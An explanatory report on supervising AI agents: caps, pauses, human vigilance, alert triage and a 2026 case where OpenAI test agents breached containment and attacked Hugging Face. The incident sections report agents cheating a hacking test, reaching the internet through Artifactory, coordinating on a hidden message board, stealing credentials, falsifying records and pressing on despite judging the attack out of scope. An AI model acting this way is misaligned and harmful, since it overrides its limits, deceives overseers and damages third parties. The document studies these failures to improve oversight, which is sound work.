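A record of an agent's ordinary activity would help its owner recognize unusual activity. Three agents edited text files 707 times in 22 days, according to Agents of Chaos' *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026). That is an average of about 11 edits per agent per day, so an agent that made several hundred in a day would be worth checking.

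### Caps and automatic pauses

A rate cap gives people more time to respond to an alert by limiting how much an agent can do in the meantime. The agent in the earlier example deleted 50 files a minute, for a total of 1,500 before staff stopped it. With a cap of 10 deletions a minute, it would have deleted 300 over the same period. With a limit of 100 deletions in total, followed by an automatic pause until someone approved more, it would have deleted 100, however long staff took to respond.

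Caps are easy to build. *AgentWall* (2026) presents a program that checks an agent's actions before they happen. In a test with a limit of 30 commands a minute, the program received 35, allowed the first 30, refused the other five and logged the refusals. A refusal is also a useful signal, but only if the software sends it to someone.

AI companies already cap how often customers can use their models. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI limits requests and tokens per minute and per day, among other measures, and refuses requests once a customer reaches any of these limits. Anthropic separately limits each organisation to 300 "create" requests a minute on its Managed Agents service. That allows 432,000 a day, so the limit is far too high to catch most mistakes. Because it covers the whole organisation, one faulty agent could also go unnoticed among the organisation's other agents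 or use up their allowance.

Websites can set caps too. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that sites slow agents down by default instead of blocking them, and set higher limits for agents that prove whom they represent. Anonymous agents would get the same limited access as anonymous people. This would be better for the journalist who compares prices than a ban on unlabelled agents, and it would still protect sites from overload.

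A spending cap on each purchase does not stop an agent from making many purchases. *RATION* (2026), a system for controlling what agents may do, therefore looks for both per-action limits and total limits in the user's request. If the warehouse manager had written "buy two pallets of white paint", the system could have set a total of two and refused the third order. But the manager wrote "keep two pallets of white paint in stock", which does not limit how many the agent may buy over time. *RATION*'s instructions prohibit the model from adding restrictions the user did not state, so someone else would have to set a monthly budget.

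A lack of progress can also trigger an automatic pause. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a design for agents that look after company software. Each agent has budgets for money, tokens, tool calls and changes per period. A "circuit breaker" stops the agent and calls a person if it repeatedly fails to fix the same thing, if the system repeatedly refuses its requests, or if a change does not improve the problem that prompted it. The last rule could have stopped the warehouse agent after its first order, since the stock figure stayed at zero. But it would also have stopped the agent after every correct order, because paint takes days to arrive. The rule would have to wait for the delivery, and until then a simpler check for repeat orders would be more useful.

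All such limits have drawbacks. An agent with a good reason to delete 5,000 files would need more than eight hours at 10 a minute, instead of an hour and 40 minutes at 50. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) concludes that budgets can reduce the quality of an agent's work and need careful tuning, and that circuit breakers keep a service available but leave tasks unfinished.

A cap can also depend on how much people can check. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and tracking how long requests wait and how quickly reviewers approve them. When the workload exceeds this maximum, the system must slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more reviewers.

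### Knight Capital

Stock markets offer a well-tested precedent, because software was trading shares too fast for people to follow long before AI agents existed. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its order software. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, described what went wrong in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

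Knight's software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old version counted the shares traded and stopped when an order was complete. Knight retired that version in 2003 but left it on its servers, and in 2005 the company moved the counting step elsewhere without retesting the old code. In July 2012 a technician forgot to install new software on one of eight servers. When trading opened on 1 August, a reused setting switched the old code back on on that server, which kept sending orders because it no longer counted what it had traded. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second.

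Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about an error that morning, between 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not usually read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. Their monitoring tool did not display the account's limit or raise alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

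The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop the orders. By the end, Knight held unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. If these had built up evenly in that account, they would have passed the limit in about a second. An automatic stop at that point would have prevented nearly all the loss.

Knight's staff looked for the fault while the software was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which switched on the old code there too and made things worse. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect from the market. A pause would have let staff stop the losses before looking for the cause.

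An SEC rule already required brokers to block orders that exceeded preset limits or appeared to be duplicates. Knight had reviewed its systems and concluded that it complied, but in that review it did not consider what would happen if the order software failed.

### Trading pauses

Exchanges can also pause trading for everyone. Under US rules that took effect in 2013, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 share index normally stops trading for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. A sharp move in one company's shares can pause trading in those shares alone for five minutes.

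Pauses like these would have been a poor substitute for Knight's own limit, because they respond to prices, not the number of orders. The SEC found price moves of more than 10% in only 37 of the 154 stocks that Knight traded by mistake.

The evidence on whether market-wide pauses work is mixed. The US pause took effect four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and a working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that it had worked as intended. But it did not always end the selling. On 16 March the index closed down 12%, well below the level that triggered the pause, though on 18 March it recovered to close down about 5%. Nobody can know how the index would have moved on those days without a pause.

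China had a worse experience with trading halts. In January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute pause after a 5% fall in the market and an early close after a 7% fall. Falling prices triggered both on 4 January and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator then suspended the system. A common explanation is that traders rushed to sell before the next halt could stop them from selling.

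This problem seems unlikely to arise when an operator pauses its own faulty agent, because the pause gives nobody else a reason to hurry. It could arise if an online marketplace paused all purchases by agents whenever demand jumped above a set limit. Agents that knew the limit might rush to buy before demand reached it.

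## How well people notice warnings

Caps and pauses give people more time to deal with a faulty agent, but someone still has to notice the warning and understand it. Many organisations depend on people to do this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 agent systems in use. People did most of the checking in 74% of the systems, and 68% ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened.

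Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the Second World War, and their results suggest that people are not very good at it.

### Long watches and rare targets

In 1943 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why air force radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. He built a test in which a pointer moved round a clock face in small, regular steps. Now and then it made a double step, which the person watching had to report. The sessions lasted more than two hours, and *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* notes that even highly motivated people struggled to stay attentive. Participants missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second, and the rate changed little after that.

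*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research since then. Mackworth found that a phone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be attentive had no effect. In a later experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes also helped a lot.

Researchers still disagree about why people miss targets. People may get worse at recognising them, become more reluctant to report anything doubtful, or stop looking for a while. *Beyond detection rate* points out that counting missed targets can't separate these explanations. Each explanation calls for a different remedy. A clearer alert would help people who can't recognise a problem, but people who are reluctant to report one may need to know that nobody will blame them for a false alarm.

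People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment from the 1960s in which people looked for a slightly larger disk in a row of six. When targets were rarer, people found a smaller share of them but also raised fewer false alarms, which suggests that they had become less willing to report a target. In most companies, harmful actions probably make up much less than 1% of agents' actions.

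People can become worse at noticing a machine's failures when it is usually reliable. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, volunteers flew a simulated aircraft while an automatic system watched the engines and sometimes failed to deal with a fault. The volunteers missed far more of these failures when the system's reliability was constant than when it varied. When watching the engines was the only task, volunteers missed few failures. People who use agents usually have other things to do. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer describes running three or four coding agents at once and checking on them when he needs to.

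In hospitals, the problem is too many alarms. Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond less to alarms after hearing many that don't matter. In a 2014 study, Barbara Drew and colleagues counted more than 2.5 million alarms from bedside monitors in five intensive care units over 31 days, including about 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Of the 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms they checked, 89% were false. They didn't measure how nurses responded, but so many false alarms could plausibly lead a nurse to stop hurrying to each one.

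### Permission requests

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* quotes an earlier figure of 93%. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before starting work. They may find a plan easier to judge than a single command, or just have more opinions about it.

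Other evidence also points to habit. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request did not make clear what approving it would do. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

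To measure whether people notice dangerous permission requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers did not know the study's purpose. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, but approving it had no real effect. Anthropic also gave the commands to auto mode, software that checks each action and blocks those it classifies as risky.

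| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the software caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 89.6%, so the testers would have added very little. They refused about 17% of the commands early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

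Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default. The test probably understates how well people do, because the testers were not working on their own files and had little to lose. It also used only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure the software's false alarm rate. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it would still have let through 11% of the commands.

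Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

People outside the software industry also approve a lot. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 of them to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. The agent attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what its user had asked for. Each participant used one of three systems:

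| System | Average requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person decides on every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Software allows routine actions and asks about the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person sets rules in advance (allow, ask or never) | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The software in the second system removed eight harmless requests and kept all seven unrequested actions in view. Unrequested actions then made up 70% of the requests instead of 39%, but people still approved 46% of those actions. Participants who could set rules chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw.

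Some participants may have welcomed the agent's initiative. Of those who decided on every action, 88% let it phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Even so, about a third let it read private messages or permanently delete an old timesheet.

### Interruptions

Users can also stop an agent while it is working. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users interrupt Claude Code in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. A turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops. Experienced users also let it work without asking for approval more often, in more than 40% of sessions for people who have used it 750 times, compared with about 20% for new users.

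Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop checking each step and instead watch for problems. This is plausible, but the figures do not show how many problems these users miss. Users who approve everything automatically may also have to interrupt more often because they no longer catch mistakes beforehand.

Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. The most common reason, at 32%, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information. In another 17%, people interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People can notice these problems without understanding the work in detail, much as they can notice a large activity footprint. However, half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to notice anything.

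The agent can also stop itself. On complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. A question from the agent is hard to miss, but the agent has no reason to ask one if it doesn't realise it has misunderstood its instructions.

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), people watched an agent use websites with manipulative designs, such as hidden fees and pre-ticked boxes. Their supervision helped avoid these designs in 14 of 16 tasks. But people often ended a task because the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions, without noticing the manipulation itself.

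Watching the agent also narrowed people's attention. Some looked only at the product the agent had chosen and missed manipulative claims about other products. Eight said they switched between the agent's written plan and its on-screen actions, and they often missed actions because the display changed so quickly.

### Errors that look like success

An agent may also finish its work without doing anything that looks suspicious. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people worked on programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes made planted errors. Participants readily noticed the errors that caused an automatic test to fail. Other errors passed the test. In one task, for example, the agent's code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds.

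Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 errors that passed the test. They usually did some extra checks, but these were often too general to help, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the billing error, because the total should have been zero. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants left an error unfixed, they rated their confidence in the result 4 or 5 out of 5.

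A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came directly after a failed test, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed another task correctly in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the real difference could be much smaller. After participants saw their results halfway through the study, the share of hidden errors they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. This fits Mackworth's finding that feedback helps, although practice may also have contributed.

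A better display does not necessarily help people find more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six cases the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

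The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

### Ten harmful actions in a million

Even perfectly attentive staff can have trouble finding a harmful action among false alarms. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, 10 of which are harmful, and its monitoring software flags 99% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones. Each day, staff would have to find about 10 harmful actions among about 10,000 false alarms.

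real alerts = 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10

false alerts = 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Only about one alert in 1,000 is real. If the security team can read 200 alerts a day and picks them at random, it will see a real one about every five days. The software flags nearly all harmful actions, but the team sees only 2% of them.

Improving the software's catch rate to 100% would add one real alert every ten days. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.01% would help much more, because the team could read all of the day's alerts, which would number only about 110. But with a stricter alert threshold, the software usually misses more harmful actions.

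Another option is for software to rank the alerts so that the team can start with the most suspicious. The benefit depends on how many of the real alerts end up in the top 200:

| Which 200 alerts the team reads | Real alerts it sees | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| A random selection | 1 every 5 days | 1 in 1,000 |
| The top 200, which include half of the real alerts | 5 a day | 1 in 40 |
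| The top 200, which include 90% of the real alerts | 9 a day | 1 in 22 |

Ranking also makes automatic pauses more practical. Pausing an agent after every alert would cause about 10,000 unnecessary pauses a day, but pausing only after the 200 highest-ranked alerts would cause about 190.

To rank alerts well, the software needs information that the first check did not use. If both checks rely on the size of a file transfer, for example, a routine backup will look suspicious to both. Knowing where the files are going and whether the user asked for the transfer could help distinguish the backup from a real threat. Auto mode uses this kind of information when an agent uploads code, checking whether the destination is public or private. After the safety company Apollo Research tested auto mode with artificial attacks, Anthropic strengthened it, mainly by giving it more context of this kind, and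 the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

The team also needs to know what the ranking gets wrong. Suppose 90% of real alerts reach the top 200 and the rest, about one a day, are among the other 9,800. If the team read 20 of those 9,800 at random every day, it would find a real one about once every 16 months. A quicker test would be to add known examples of harmful actions and see where the software ranks them.

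Planted examples can also test the staff. Airports do this by inserting fake images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. If the security team recognised harmful actions only as often as Anthropic's testers did, it would identify about one of the nine real alerts it saw each day. Planted examples would also make targets less rare and give staff regular feedback, which should help them stay attentive. But staff would have to spend time reading the examples, and they might dismiss a real alert as another test.

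### What makes a warning work

A warning should be rare and usually right. Wolfe found that people overlook rare targets, but his volunteers had to search about 100 images for each one that contained a tool. People don't have to search like that when an alert appears twice a month and is usually right. Yan's results suggest that sending fewer requests is not enough by itself, since people who received fewer, more relevant requests were no better at refusing the bad ones.

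People notice somewhat more when a warning interrupts their work. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai et al., 2026), 303 people worked with agents that an attacker had secretly compromised. With a single warning at the start, only 8.6% noticed anything odd. This rose to 20% with a reminder beside every reply, and to 25% with an alert that stopped their work when the agent produced something suspicious. The alert worked best where checking was easy. It raised the share who noticed from 9.8% to 50% in a task that involved reviewing search results, but only from 7.9% to 15% in a travel-planning task, which took more effort to check.

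A specific warning can do some of the checking for people. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. This looks harmless unless the user knows that the agent has copied the full invoice details into the file. The researchers showed requests like this to 80 volunteers in four formats:

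| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a sentence stating the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

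For the invoices, the sentence in the last format explained that the attachment came from the raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The difference between the last two formats could be due to chance, but the overall trend suggests that relevant details help. These details also take time to read, which is another reason to keep requests rare. Someone who handles 100 requests a day would spend about 55 minutes on the most specific format, compared with 27 minutes on the short description.

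Half of the requests in this study were unsafe, as were 7 of the 18 actions in Yan's. People may do worse at work, where they might see hundreds of harmless requests before a dangerous one.

A warning should also go to a named person. None of these experiments with agents tested this, because each participant was the only one who could respond. The best evidence comes from emergencies. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students heard someone over an intercom who seemed to be having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear it, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. An email about a faulty agent is much less dramatic, but members of a team might also assume that a colleague is dealing with it.

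Finally, the recipient needs a clear action to take, such as pressing a button that pauses the agent. An even safer design pauses the agent first and has the button restart it. Some participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study also wanted to suggest an alternative instead of just accepting or rejecting the agent's proposal.

Some decisions may be better made before an agent starts work than in response to a warning. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they also oversee agents by setting limits and planning the work together beforehand. Claude Code's users seem to examine plans more critically than commands, so it may be better to set important limits during planning. For example, an invoice agent's user could prohibit sending raw data before the work begins, and software could enforce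 the rule.

There is much less evidence about third parties. In most of these studies, participants knew that they were working with an agent and what it was supposed to do, while the clinic's receptionist knew neither. A useful experiment would show receptionists the same forty bookings and a button to put them on hold, with and without a message saying that one AI agent had made them all. It could measure how many pressed the button and how many patients they turned away first.

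## What people noticed in the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had noticed signs of trouble three times in the previous seven weeks, so the incident left an unusually detailed record of how people respond to warnings outside an experiment.

The agents that broke in were working on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to hack a program and retrieve a secret code. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and many agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they could fetch software through Artifactory, a service inside OpenAI's research network. Agents found ways to use Artifactory to reach the internet and leave one another messages.

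OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. Together with Hugging Face's statements, it gives this record:

| Signal | Who saw it, and what they understood | Who could act | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May: an agent uses the message board, and agents reach the internet | An OpenAI team saw activity that the rules did not allow | OpenAI | No stop on record |
| 27 June: a security tool detects scanning inside the research network | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and found the message board | OpenAI's on-call staff | Advised that the test did not need to stop |
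| 4–5 July: Artifactory fails under heavy activity | Responders found that an intruder had administrator-level control | OpenAI's incident responders | Took Artifactory offline on 5 July and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 11–13 July: Hugging Face's security tools detect suspicious activity | The alert had too low a priority | Hugging Face, which could block the agents but not stop them | Cut off access 58 hours after the first leak |
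| 16 July: Hugging Face announces the break-in | OpenAI staff saw a possible risk to OpenAI's data | OpenAI | Contacted Hugging Face the next day |
| 19 July: a security tool detects unusual use of internal accounts | Responders traced it to ExploitGym | OpenAI's incident responders | Began stopping the tests after five and a half hours |
| 20 July: the same stolen passwords turn up in both investigations | Both companies saw that they were probably investigating the same incident | OpenAI | Blocked ExploitGym completely that day |

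### Warnings before the break-in

On 12 May, an agent in a training run posted the first message on the board, asking for a missing file. About two weeks later, an internal team saw an agent using the board. OpenAI has not said how the team interpreted this or whom it told. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some early signals should have led to an earlier response.

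Missing a signal during training can do lasting damage, because training reinforces whatever earns a model a reward. The research model behind most of the break-in was in training while agents were using the message board. OpenAI found that agents increasingly shared data without permission during one of that model's training runs. It thinks this probably made a message board a more obvious idea in July. Stopping the activity in May might therefore have changed how the model behaved weeks later.

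The response to the alert on 27 June is harder to explain. The alert came within about a day of agents first gaining administrator access to Artifactory. The on-call staff correctly worked out that ExploitGym agents were using the service as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network, but they advised that the test did not have to stop.

OpenAI has not given its reasons. One possibility is that ExploitGym agents are supposed to hack, so an alert about hacking that would be alarming elsewhere can look like a sign that the test is working.

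The agents carried on for another week, until their activity brought Artifactory down late on 4 July. An outage is easy to notice without reading logs, but this one came eight days after the agents had gained administrator access, and it did not show what had caused it.

Responders worked quickly once they investigated. They opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July and had a rebuilt Artifactory running by 01:16 UTC the next morning. They blocked the weakness they had found and removed the shared password that agents had been using. But the agents in the next round of tests still had unsolvable tasks and a shared service where they could look for other weaknesses.

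Testing resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight, agents were on the internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. Rebuilding Artifactory had wiped the old one. The people leading the response did not know the old board had existed, although on-call staff had found it eight days earlier. On 19 July, eleven and a half days after the agents got back online, an alert from OpenAI's security tools exposed the renewed activity.

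### A weekend at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's defences first reacted to the agents on 10 July. Its systems rejected some of them as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The agents then looked for a way round the block. Automatic filters can turn away thousands of bots without anyone looking at the results.

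At 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, an agent obtained confidential information, including passwords, from one of Hugging Face's production computers. At 16:07 an agent ran its first command there. Less than 13 hours later, agents had administrator-level access to several groups of computers.

Accounts differ on whether Hugging Face's security tools connected the signals of the attack. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* says that several tools produced signals, but nothing connected these into a single picture during the attack. *An autonomous agent ran 17,600 actions against Hugging Face*, by the security company Miggo, reports that the tools did connect them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) supports Miggo's account, crediting the discovery to AI software that links related signals. Miggo and noze agree that the alert's priority was too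 low.

The agents' last action came at 14:14 on Monday, 58 hours after the first leak and 46 hours after the first command. A low-priority alert on a Saturday can easily go unanswered until Monday. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also fell on weekends. That may be a coincidence, but agents keep working when most staff are at home.

Hugging Face's response was only one reason the attack wound down. METR found that many agents stopped at about 01:30 on Sunday, including all eleven it had identified as the main coordinators. METR does not know why, but suspects that an external process ended them. If they had kept going until Monday, the delay might have done Hugging Face much more harm.

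Hugging Face could lock the agents out but not switch them off. One agent mistook the lockout for an overloaded server and decided to wait. From 13 July, agents turned back to OpenAI's network. Since 9 July, they had also been running code on a computer that a customer was renting from Modal, a cloud company. METR reports that Hugging Face contacted Modal on 13 July to have the agents locked out of that computer too.

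### Tracing the agents to OpenAI

When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it knew that AI agents were responsible but not which model they used. It had worked out what they did by having other AI agents read more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first had refused to process the attack data, so it ran an openly available model on its own computers.

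OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe. Two days later, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about activity in its research network:

| Time on 19 July | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The tool detects unusual use of internal accounts |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets |
| 15:59 | Agents take control of the computer underneath Artifactory |
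| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym tests |

The alert came 2 hours and 40 minutes before the agents read the secrets. In terms of the delay formula, detection was early enough, but attending to the alert, deciding what to do and stopping the agents took more than five and a half hours in total.

On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face passwords among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the passwords after the break-in. It had also come across the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its own investigation, though it is not clear when. These traces happened to connect the break-in to OpenAI, as an agent identifier is designed to do, but only nine days after it happened. If Hugging Face had recognised the server's name on 13 July,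 a phone call to OpenAI might have stopped the agents six days earlier.

OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July and said its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the alert on 19 July, but the announcement did not mention the signals from May and June.

### Three actions a minute

Hugging Face later recovered a record of 17,613 actions. They are spread unevenly over the four and a half days, according to noze's summary:

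| Day | Actions | Average per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July (from 02:28) | 3,779 | 2.9 |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 0.8 |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 5.3 |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 2.7 |
| 13 July (until 14:14) | 1,130 | 1.3 |

The whole period lasted about 108 hours, which gives an average of fewer than three actions a minute:

17,613 ÷ 108 ≈ 163 an hour ≈ 2.7 a minute

A person clicking through a website could keep up with that for a while, though not for four and a half days.

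Whether this pace would stand out depends on how busy the system is. On a service that normally gets 100 requests an hour, 163 more would set off a simple alert within the first hour. On a service that gets a million requests an hour, give or take 1,000, even a running total set to give one false alarm a month would need about five days on average to detect the increase, and by then the attack would have been over.

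Hugging Face had even less evidence than these figures indicate, because much of the activity on 9 July took place on other companies' computers. Most of the 17,613 actions also failed (Fortune, 2026).

Counting rare kinds of action separately would probably have worked better. Three extra page requests a minute mean little on a busy website. But a program that gains control of the computer it runs on, or an ordinary account that starts reading the passwords for a whole group of computers, should be rare enough to check every time.

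The agents left many more traces inside OpenAI. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July. The agents split their files into small pieces, so the total came to about 1.1 million entries, or roughly 150 a minute. METR had the impression that ordinary use accounted for less than 5% of the remaining entries in the part of Artifactory that held the board.

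An alert based on the number of new entries might have exposed the board within days or hours. Staff had a recent reason to watch for heavy activity, which had caused the outage on 4 July. OpenAI's new protections include checks for unusual traffic volumes on approved network connections.

### No agent raised the alarm

About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Any of them could in principle have warned a person.

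To find out whether any did, two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment for the work. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model to search about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning for agents that considered reporting the others. They found three to six real examples, and none of those agents contacted anyone.

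One agent decided that reporting exposed passwords was not its task. Another wrote, "We can notify? No user." The agents did not look for a way to reach a person, even when they had thought of doing so. Some treated the message board as the authority instead. One of them saw a private key in a log and asked the other agents for urgent containment.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to join in. On the computer rented from Modal, one agent found login details for an email account. It asked the others whether it could write to a researcher to request access to a dataset. Another agent vetoed the plan because it might amount to manipulating a person. So at least one agent could probably have contacted people, but it considered doing so only to get data.

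The search may have missed some agents that thought about reporting. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR warns that it made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. Some transcripts also contain entries that agents falsified. An actual warning would have been harder to miss, because whoever received it would probably have come forward.

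The agents seem to have had no easy way to report problems, so it is unclear whether more would have reported them if it had been easy. OpenAI is now training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. This training could keep an agent from joining an attack but might not lead it to report one.

### What reasoning monitors might have caught

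OpenAI also has software that checks its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Before the incident, the software monitored many training runs and most of the company's internal coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that the version it was using in August would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. If the break-in began with the first leak, at 04:38 on 11 July, the page would have arrived before agents found the Hugging Face passwords they used.

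The estimate is plausible because the agents were open about their reasoning. One noted that the attack was "outside intended scope", then decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

But OpenAI made the estimate afterwards, and it used lessons from the incident to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour. The monitors may do less well when agents misbehave in a new way. The estimate also doesn't include a false alarm rate, which would affect how seriously staff took an alert. And it covers only the time to detect the problem, not whether staff would then act. The people on call on 27 June also received an alert, and they let the test continue.

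### New rules for alerts and pauses

Both companies have changed how they respond to alerts. Hugging Face now pages someone within minutes of a high-severity signal, on any day of the week.

OpenAI's changes go further because the company can stop its own agents. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system with several stages. Simple detectors check everything the model generates and pass anything suspicious to more powerful detectors that need more computing power. The system must cover all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

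OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after the system detects something concerning. If an agent seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. These teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The most important change is that staff now have a reason to pause the test whenever they are unsure, whereas in June the question was whether it had to stop. The June alert was genuine, so under the new rule it should have led to a pause if the system gave it the highest priority.

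These targets allow up to an hour between detection and a pause. If that hour had started with the alert at 12:03 on 19 July, staff would have paused the test by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the secrets.

On 11 July, an agent uploaded a malicious file to Hugging Face at 04:35. By 05:04, 29 minutes later, the stolen passwords were on the message board for other agents to use. To prevent this, OpenAI would have had to respond to an earlier event, such as the agents' return to the internet on 8 July.

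OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if the people it pages do not respond quickly. Eventually it wants software to shut down the most severe cases without waiting for a person. It is building tools that can stop every test of a particular type at once, which would help when hundreds of agents are involved.

These measures could still fail if staff receive too many false alarms. Pausing a large training run is expensive, so staff may be tempted to dismiss an alert before checking it properly. The requirement to establish that the alert is false is meant to prevent this, but it will be hard to enforce late at night after a week of harmless alerts.

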